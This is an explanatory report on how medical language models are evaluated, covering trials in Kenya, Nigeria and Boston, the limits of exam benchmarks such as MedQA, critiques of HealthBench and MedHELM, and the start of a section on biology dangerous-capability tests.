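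Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

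The raw rates slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted result favours using it. This can happen when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. At Penda's Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
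|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 32 of 1,500 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. In the trial, the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics. This count overstates how consistent the results were, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics.

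There were slightly more treatment failures with the tool than without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. NPR reported the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures.

Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to AI Consult, but there were too few events to rule out a rare harm.

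### What the trial could have detected

The smallest difference that a trial of this size can reliably detect is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here, p is the failure rate and n is the number of patients in each group. The factor 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a failure rate of 2% and 4,700 patients per group:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 4,700) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

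This assumes that every patient provides independent information. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients who each see a different clinician. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that clustering would increase the variance by half. That raises the smallest difference the trial could detect to about 1 percentage point. The trial was therefore large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, the effect they had planned for.

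The trial could reliably detect a benefit only if AI Consult halved treatment failures, and the earlier study gave little reason to expect so large an effect. In that study, treatment errors were 13% less common with the tool. If treatment failures fell by the same share, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The drop could be larger if the tool were best at catching dangerous errors, but halving the rate would take a drop several times larger than 0.3 points.

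The tool may have had a benefit that the trial did not detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. If the true effect were five per 1,000, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about three times in ten. The result is evidence against a very large benefit, because the interval for the odds ratio excludes a halving of the odds.

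A benefit too small for this trial to detect could still be worth having. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevented one failure in every 200 patients, each prevented failure would cost $8 in model fees. Penda handles roughly 400,000 visits a year, so it would have 2,000 fewer failures annually. But the interval is also consistent with one extra failure per 1,000 patients, or 400 a year.

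Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By the formula above, a trial that large could detect a difference of about 0.2 points before allowing for clustering.

### Process measures and patient outcomes

A process measure records what clinicians did or wrote, such as whether they chose the right drug. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two. Researchers can more easily attribute a change in process to a model. An outcome such as death matters more, but it has many other causes.

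In the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those with AI Consult better on most process measures. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the better ratings may sometimes have reflected GPT-4o's wording.

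More specific measures showed little difference between the groups. Among patients with fever whose prescriptions the researchers examined, 42% in the AI group received correct antibiotic treatment (which could mean no antibiotic), compared with 46% in the other group. The researchers also found no clear difference in how clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real differences. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which was more than the model cost.

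Better decisions may not affect a patient's recovery within two weeks. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses get better even after a poor prescription. Raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of what the raters called errors evidently did not lead to a failure that the trial would count.

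Some errors could still cause harm later. Unnecessary antibiotics contribute to resistance, and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years afterwards. If a clinician sent the woman with the headache home without steroids and she lost her sight in the third week, the trial would have missed it, because follow-up ended on day 14. The link between process and outcome is strong in her case but weak for someone with a cold.

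Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20% of these warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody introduced incentives to increase uptake during the trial, so the results show how clinicians respond to the tool when they are free to ignore it.

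Clinicians sometimes followed bad advice too. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a separate safety study in 16 Kenyan clinics, which found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians at least partly followed them in 59% of those visits, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In the trial, clinicians at least partly followed 77% of the red warnings, most of which were sound. The samples differ, but the figures suggest that clinicians were only moderately good at telling good advice from bad.

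The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Some clinicians in this group had probably used the tool in the earlier study, where clinicians learned to avoid mistakes that triggered red warnings. Any habits they kept would have made the two groups more alike. Regular audits at Penda may also have left less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic.

### Plans judged by doctors who had seen the patient

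Reviewers who read notes cannot know what the clinician failed to notice or write down. Abaluck and colleagues addressed this in a study of 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it.

A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient separately, and later rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Both plans were for the same patient on the same day, so any difference between them came from the revision. Because neither plan affected treatment, the study cannot show whether patients would have recovered better under the revised one.

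The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the feedback, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The physicians saw much less improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and revision lowered this by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a medicine or care instructions (by 2.5 and 2.2 points) but contained more tests that the physicians considered useless. The ratings cover only about 450 patients because a software error showed the physicians the original plan first during the opening weeks.

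#### Laboratory tests

The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. The results gave them a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan.

The model's feedback led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was useful because the study took place outside malaria season. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia, one of which was positive. That rate of about 4% was lower than the 11% among everyone the researchers assessed for anaemia, so the model was not picking out the patients likely to have it. One of the 15 added tests for urinary infection was positive. The number of missed cases did not fall significantly for any of the three conditions, and neither did the rate of wrong treatment.

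A health worker also removed one malaria test that would have been positive, but kept the malaria drug in the plan. The model had advised confirming a positive result before starting treatment.

#### Why academic reviewers disagreed

Three academic physicians from a university and teaching hospital in Kano reviewed the records of 59 patients. They saw both of the health worker's plans, the on-site physician's notes and the test results, but never met the patients. The table shows how much revision reduced each problem, according to each group of physicians.

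| Problem in the plan | Reduction according to academic reviewers | Reduction according to on-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 15.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 12.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.4 points | 6.5 points |

All three reductions were statistically significant for the academic reviewers, and none were for the on-site physicians. The on-site figures are less precise because only one physician rated each plan. The two groups' results barely differed on long-term harm, but the groups disagreed more clearly about which plan was better overall. The academics judged the revised plan less harmful 25 percentage points more often than they did the original. The on-site physicians leaned towards the original by 7 points, which could easily be chance.

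The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physicians considered the original plan especially harmful or saw a large change after revision. The improvement the academics saw in these difficult or contested cases may not apply to the other patients.

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have thought that the extra treatment would not solve the problem the patient came in with, or that the patient would not keep taking the drugs. Abaluck and colleagues cannot say which group was right.

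Their study still gives a reason for caution about the Kenyan results, since the raters there also worked from notes. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the notes, its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. AI Consult may have changed the notes in ways that improved another language model's ratings more than a doctor's.

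#### Good and bad recommendations

To find out why the feedback helped so little, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the on-site physician's plan. The feedback included an average of 3.8 recommended changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

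The health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plans closer together and 34% of those that would have moved them further apart, so they were almost unable to distinguish between the two kinds.

Poor notes explain only a small part of the model's unhelpful advice. When the researchers replaced the health worker's notes on the symptoms and examination with the physician's, the model gave better advice about tests but not about prescriptions. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

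The physician's plan was an imperfect standard, because physicians did not order a blood test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. A recommendation that differed from the plan could therefore still have been right. However, the laboratory results give little sign that the model found cases the physicians had missed.

### AMIE with real patients

In Kenya and Nigeria, the models advised health workers. Google's AMIE had written better plans than doctors in consultations with actors, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested it directly with patients. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent but non-emergency appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor,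 who received the transcript and a summary.

This version of AMIE was a general-purpose Gemini 2.5 model with detailed instructions for each stage of the conversation. Google had not given it extra medical training.

#### Who took part

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the 140 eligible patients who gave verbal consent, 114 started a conversation and 100 finished it. Two of those 100 did not attend their appointment, leaving 98 for analysis.

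Staff had already checked that the patients did not need emergency care. Participants had to be existing patients with a single complaint, speak English as their main language, and own a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone coming about their mental health. Participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent-care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

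During the chat, two patients turned out to have a different concern from the one listed for their appointment. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, so the researchers excluded both patients.

#### Live supervision

A physician watched every conversation by video call and shared screen, and had to stop it if the patient was in danger or badly distressed, if AMIE's messages might cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 completed conversations needed stopping.

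The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. They spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as a future one. They also talked to each patient afterwards and could correct any other errors. The study therefore shows that AMIE worked safely under close supervision with patients whom staff had already screened. It cannot show how AMIE would handle an emergency, because none of the patients needed emergency care.

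#### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%). The 90% figure allows up to seven suggestions, so it is a poor measure of whether AMIE would have shown a patient which possibility to take most seriously.

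AMIE may also have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. The treating doctors could read its suggestions before making their own diagnosis, and for 52 patients no test confirmed the doctor's diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. This could be because doctors sometimes adopted its suggestions, or because the untested illnesses were easier to diagnose.

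Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors' without being told which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, whereas AMIE had outperformed doctors in the actor studies. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

In the studies with actors, doctors had to work by text chat. In Boston, doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's summary, while AMIE had only the conversation. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), by two of the Google researchers, argues that AMIE's less practical plans were to be expected given what it could not see. That is plausible, since someone who cannot examine a patient may need to order more tests.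 But because the doctors had more information, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from what AMIE was missing and how much from its judgement.

#### No comparison group

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so the researchers could not compare these visits with ordinary ones. Doctors read AMIE's output and returned a survey for 44 visits. They found AMIE helpful in 75% of those visits and said it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. Those changes might have improved patients' care, made no difference or led to unnecessary tests.

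Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefits over usual care, and say larger controlled studies will follow. The Boston study came out as a preprint in March 2026 and does not appear to have been published in a journal.

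## Why exam knowledge does not settle clinical performance

Most of the red warnings that GPT-4o produced in the Kenyan clinics were sound, but the trial could not establish that they improved patients' outcomes. An AI system's medical knowledge is only one of several things that determine whether it helps a patient, and exam questions mainly measure that knowledge.

### The chain from facts to outcome

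Suppose the woman with the headache consults a chatbot at home. Its advice can save her sight only if it gets information about her jaw and her eye, then identifies that she may have arteritis and needs treatment today. She has to understand that "today" rules out waiting for an eye test, and go. The steroids then have to help, which they won't if the damage has already happened.

The chance that all of this happens is a product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

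P(benefit) = P(facts obtained) × P(conclusion right) × P(advice understood) × P(advice followed) × P(following it changes the outcome)

An exam vignette supplies the facts, so the first probability is 1, and the test ends once the candidate has chosen an answer. The score therefore mainly estimates the second probability. The figures below are invented to show how much the second probability matters.

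| | Starting point | Better exam score | Better questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed facts obtained | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Conclusion right, given the facts | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Advice understood | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Advice followed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Following it changes the outcome | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who benefit, out of 1,000 | 130 | 141 | 173 |

Raising the model's accuracy on complete cases from 90% to 98% removes four-fifths of its errors on those cases, but only about 11 more patients in 1,000 benefit. The number who benefit always rises by about 9% (0.98 ÷ 0.90 = 1.09), so the gain is small when few patients benefited before. If the other four probabilities were close to 100%, the same improvement would help nearly 80 more patients in 1,000. Exam knowledge therefore matters most where someone else has already gathered the facts and will reliably act on the answer.

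The formula leaves out harm from bad advice and patients who go to hospital for the wrong reason but get the right treatment anyway. The steps can also affect each other. A model needs to know about arteritis to ask about chewing, so more knowledge could improve its questions too.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar breakdown to the Oxford experiment with members of the public. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the doctors' full scenario, 83% when given a single message written by a lay person, and 64% over a whole conversation. Users named one in their final answer 34% of the time. The last three steps therefore kept 87%, 77% and 53% of the correct answers from the step before.

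Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could address about half of the loss, because researchers can test models on realistic messages and conversations. The other half depends on what users do afterwards, which researchers cannot measure with any set of conversations. The even split is approximate, because the size of each early step depends on the order in which researchers change the conditions, and part of the last step may come from the scoring, which required participants to name a disease. The loss at the second step is also odd, since a longer conversation gives the user a chance to add missing facts, but it may be partly because some users did not ask for a diagnosis.

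The first link can also fail without any sign from the model. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, an opinion article led by staff of the company Atman Labs, cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, models of this kind reached the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers cut the history to a fifth of its content, the share of cases in which a model indicated that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not get longer.

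### Why exam scores say something about doctors

Studies of patient deaths suggest that exams are still useful for licensing doctors, even though exams cover so little of the chain. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) examined 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. The 2,525 attending doctors had all trained abroad and taken Step 2 of the USMLE. A score one standard deviation higher (about 20 points) was associated with a 4% lower risk of death, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals.

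*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link among 150,907 patients with five serious conditions. The doctors in this study also included graduates of American medical schools, and the score combined all three Steps. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is roughly 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 27. The researchers worked at NBME, which helps to run the exam and has an interest in the result. But their data probably understate the link, because people who failed the exam never treated these patients.

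The strongest evidence comes from a different exam, which American doctors take after residency to become certified in internal medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 455,120 hospital stays under the care of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors, and compares doctors within the same hospital. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter.

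Exam scores predict some outcomes better than others. *Do the selection criteria of internal medicine residency program predict resident performance?* found that, at one residency programme, Step 2 scores predicted results on later written exams but did not predict residents' performance well. A review, *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, found that how well the scores predicted performance varied with the specialty and the measure. British doctors who did poorly in postgraduate exams were more likely to face sanctions later, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*.

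One explanation for these links is that doctors acquire knowledge and practical skill together. A doctor who scores well has usually spent years on the wards and learned, partly by asking patients about it, that jaw pain matters, so the score is also an indirect measure of skills the exam doesn't test.

A second finding by Gray and colleagues complicates this explanation. Supervisors who had watched the same doctors work rated them at the end of residency, and those ratings predicted none of the outcomes. If exam scores worked only as a sign of bedside skill, the supervisors' ratings should have predicted deaths at least as well. Perhaps supervisors rate too generously or inconsistently to separate good doctors from average ones. Or knowledge itself may save lives once a doctor's other skills are adequate. In that case, residency would bring every doctor's questioning and explaining up to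 a reasonable level, and the remaining differences in knowledge would then affect patient outcomes.

Under either explanation, the forecast relies on training that everyone in these studies had completed. None of the studies included someone who had read every textbook but never met a patient, the closest human equivalent of a language model that scores 95% on MedQA. A model can get that score without the skills that a doctor with the same score would almost certainly have, so the evidence on doctors does not carry over to it.

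### Testing the inference on models

Researchers can test directly whether exam scores predict how well models do with patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) matched each MedQA question to ten notes from a large academic hospital in which the doctor's plan included the correct drug or diagnosis from that question. The study then tested seven models on both the exam questions and the real cases, which had no answer options.

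The first three columns of figures below come from Alaa and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them, assuming every question had the same number of matched cases.

| Model | MedQA correct | Real cases correct | Real cases correct if the MedQA answer was right | Real cases correct if it was wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
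| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Across these seven models, the correlation between the two scores is close to zero, though Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the real cases, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on the real cases. For five of the seven models, the last column shows that accuracy was at least 17 points higher on cases whose exam question the model had answered correctly. This is a fairer comparison than the one Alaa and colleagues use to conclude that a right answer on MedQA is a weak predictor of success on matching patients. They rely on the fourth column being only 1 to 14 points above the third. Knowing the answer helped a model with related patients, but overall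 MedQA scores did not predict which model would handle patients best.

The experiment was a demonstration with old models. The set-up may not have suited GPT-4, which often gave no answer to the real notes and scored 71% on MedQA, well below the roughly 86% that other researchers have found. A drug or diagnosis in a doctor's plan is also only loosely comparable to the answer to an exam question.

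### Why scores near the ceiling cannot rank models

Current models score so high on MedQA that the differences between their scores carry little information. With 1,273 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Suppose two models disagree on 60 questions, with the first right on 35 and the second right on 25. The first leads by 0.8 points, but tossing a coin for each of the 60 questions would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

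Problems with the questions also limit what exam scores can show. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) criticises MedQA because some of its questions omit information needed to answer them. A model that scores 95% has missed about 64 questions. If 30 of those were faulty, nearly half of its errors would not be evidence of gaps in its medical knowledge, and a model could raise its score by guessing what the question writer intended. It could also score higher because it had seen the answers in training, since the questions have been public for years.

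Even a real difference of two points in exam scores would barely affect clinical performance, because models differ far more in the other skills it requires. In Ravenda and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna beat GLM 5.3 Flash by 4 points when both had the full case, but lost by 7 when they had to interview the patient.

### The construct-validity critique

Alaa and colleagues argue that medical AI researchers have borrowed their tests from human education without checking what those tests measure in a machine. Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as depression, which nobody can measure directly. Among other checks, they see whether a depression questionnaire's scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses and whether its questions cover the whole condition. A questionnaire that asked only about sleep and appetite might predict some outcomes but miss low mood.

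By the second standard, MedQA covers clinical work unevenly. Alaa and colleagues found that diagnosis makes up a larger share of MedQA than of real clinical notes, and treatment a smaller share. MedQA's vignettes also mention far fewer medical concepts than a typical note, because their writers left out whatever the question didn't need.

In *NEJM AI* in February 2025, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley and two colleagues called for the field to move away from exam benchmarks. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji worried that hospitals and companies were using systems with patients because of optimism based on exam scores. She also said that multiple-choice questions do not indicate how real doctors perform. That is too strong given the studies of patient deaths, but her case against testing models with such questions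 doesn't depend on it.

Weak evidence of validity is common outside medicine too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from major research conferences. It found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just under a third compared results with a more realistic setting.

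These percentages depend on judgement, and two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately well. A benchmark without such evidence may still be valid. The critique therefore shows that a high exam score is poor grounds for trusting a model with patients, but not that the model would do badly with them. Some models with high scores have done well.

### Three other explanations

People who think the gap between exam scores and clinical performance is exaggerated usually blame old models, poor prompting and product design, or unrealistic tests. Each of these explains some of the evidence.

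#### Old models

Better models have closed part of the gap. Llama 2 and related models were much less accurate than doctors at diagnosing abdominal emergencies from hospital files, but MIRA later outperformed doctors on similar files. The models in the Oxford experiment also had plenty of room to improve at choosing the right level of care.

The models' age explains much less of the loss in naming conditions, because the same models nearly always named a relevant one when working alone. Most of those correct answers were lost either during the conversation or when the user gave a final answer. The drop in interactive tests also persists in newer models. Models from 2026 still lost 25 points or more when they had to interview patients in Hx2Dx. Newer models may yet ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, but MedQA could not measure that progress because it tests neither skill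 and its scores are already near the maximum.

#### Prompting and product design

Small design changes have had large effects. In Hua and colleagues' invented cases, a short instruction stopped assistants from opening with home care advice. Versions of Gemini that interviewed Fitbit users were about 28% more accurate than one that let the user lead the conversation. In Kenya, coaching and peer comparisons helped halve the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, with no change to the model.

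This explanation is probably right about much of the gap, and it is a reason not to rely on exams. If the same model with the same MedQA score gives good or poor results depending on a few lines of instruction, a buyer has to test the whole product. Design has not solved every problem, however. Hua and colleagues' instruction did not lead the models to choose better questions, and health workers in Nigeria followed good and bad recommendations at almost the same rate.

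*Benchmark bickering*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, describes a similar result from nearly 1,500 patient visits in Kenya. The model's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes. When they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one. Clearer displays might help, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

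#### Unrealistic tests

Some alarming results came partly from the test's format. Several models failed to recommend emergency care for an asthma attack when they had to choose a letter, but recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Kucharski also quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who said that OpenAI had rerun Ramaswamy and colleagues' evaluation of ChatGPT Health, letting the model reply freely and ask follow-up questions. In over 80% of the apparently worrying cases, the model asked for more context. Asking is better than giving false reassurance, but the rerun did not involve patients, who might have ignored the question or answered it wrongly.

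Tests can also be unrealistic in ways that favour the model. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a study of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 visits. That figure covered only cases in which the system's confidence passed a set threshold, and the match fell to 87.0% in cases below it. The study also excluded visits in which the patient had several unrelated problems or many diagnoses were still possible.

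Artificial test conditions cannot explain disappointing results in working clinics, where the patients were real and clinicians could use the model as they liked. Anyone who dismisses a bad result as unrealistic should apply the same standard to good ones. Kucharski points out that OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI tool, announced a perfect score on the USMLE and later attacked the benchmarks in a study that ranked the tool below general-purpose models. He asks whether people would have called the exam unrepresentative if the tool had done badly on it.

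### HealthBench

With HealthBench, OpenAI tried to replace exam questions with something closer to what people ask a chatbot. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. The model being tested writes a reply, and a second model, the grader, adds or deducts points using criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI found its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

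HealthBench covers more of the chain than MedQA does because its criteria can reward a reply for seeking more context or telling someone to get care. It still tests only one reply. Many of the conversations have several turns, but these are already written, and the model adds only the last message. Nobody answers the model's questions, so the test can't show whether it would use the answers well. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) found the same limit in every reusable benchmark it reviewed, and noted that developers had not drawn on the experience of the people who would use the systems.

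HealthBench Professional applies the method to clinicians' questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own and 43.7 for answers written by physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. However, Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI deliberately included extra difficult conversations. OpenAI also built the benchmark and tested its own products on it.

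The physicians' score of 43.7 could mean that doctors write poor answers, or that the criteria reward things a busy doctor would leave out. The MedHELM researchers, who built a rival set of tests, argue that the original HealthBench favours exhaustive, cautious replies. OpenEvidence complained that its tool had lost 20% on one item for not using a particular email header.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, some of which bundle several requirements. In an invented example, a criterion for the woman with the headache gives 6 points for recommending "at least one of the following: same-day steroids, a blood test, an urgent eye examination". A reply that recommends only the blood test gets all 6 points, but it would get 2 if each item were worth 2 points.

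When Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria and regraded the same replies, scores fell by as much as 15.9 points on the affected conversations. Across the whole benchmark, six models lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points, and their ranking did not change. The benchmark may therefore be more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how good each one is. Splitting isn't always right, though, because a physician may have meant any one of the items to be enough.

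### MedHELM

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) tests a much wider range of work. With the help of 29 clinicians, the researchers listed 121 tasks, including suggesting diagnoses, writing discharge instructions and assigning billing codes. They then assembled 37 benchmarks, some using real patient records, to cover these tasks.

The nine models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, were better at some kinds of work than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes but 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. A single exam score would not show that difference. Rankings on general AI leaderboards also did not reliably match rankings on medical tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on the leaderboards but the 44th on medical tasks.

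MedHELM covers many kinds of tasks but tests most of them thinly, with just one benchmark for each of 15 of its 22 groups of tasks. Three language models grade the written answers, and the researchers compared their grades with clinicians' on only 56 answers. The agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the 0.43 among the clinicians, so neither the models' grades nor the clinicians' are a firm standard. Fourteen of the datasets are private, which keeps them out of models' training data, but Warner and colleagues object that this also stops other researchers from repeating the work. MedHELM does not test models working alongside clinicians, which the researchers left for future work.

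### Whether the new scores predict results with users

OpenAI uses HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to track its progress in health, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. That would be reasonable if people got better results from models with higher scores. No known study has tested whether they do, for either of these benchmarks or for MedHELM. All three resemble clinical work more closely than MedQA does, which is a good reason to prefer them. But licensing questions also looked realistic to the people who first used them to test models.

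Raman and colleagues point out that drug researchers have dealt with a similar problem. Researchers sometimes measure a substitute, such as a blood result, because the outcome that matters would take too long to observe. They can safely rely on the substitute only after other trials have shown that it tracks the real outcome. Raman and colleagues propose that developers publish a card stating each benchmark's assumptions about users, and that anyone deploying a model test the doubtful assumptions in turn, ending with experiments on what users do. They have not yet shown that the cards would change anyone's decisions.

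Validating a benchmark this way would take a large study that randomly assigns people to models with different scores and compares how well the people do. The Oxford experiment collected 600 responses per model but tested only three models, far too few to estimate the correlation between benchmark scores and users' results. At that rate, testing ten models would require 6,000 responses, and even then a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.9.

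## What fixed tests can and cannot say about dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments also give models written tests to look for danger, for instance to find out whether a model knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Three conclusions are common, and each needs its own evidence:

- The model scored high, so it is dangerous.
- The model scored low, so it is safe.
- The model scored high, so people who use it can do much more than they could without it.

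The third claim is about uplift. Researchers have tested it most directly in biology, where the evidence looks a lot like the evidence from medicine.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, has questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the candidate must pick all the correct ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. Like MedQA, the Virology Capabilities Test is static. An expert has already described the problem, and the candidate does not have to carry out the repair.

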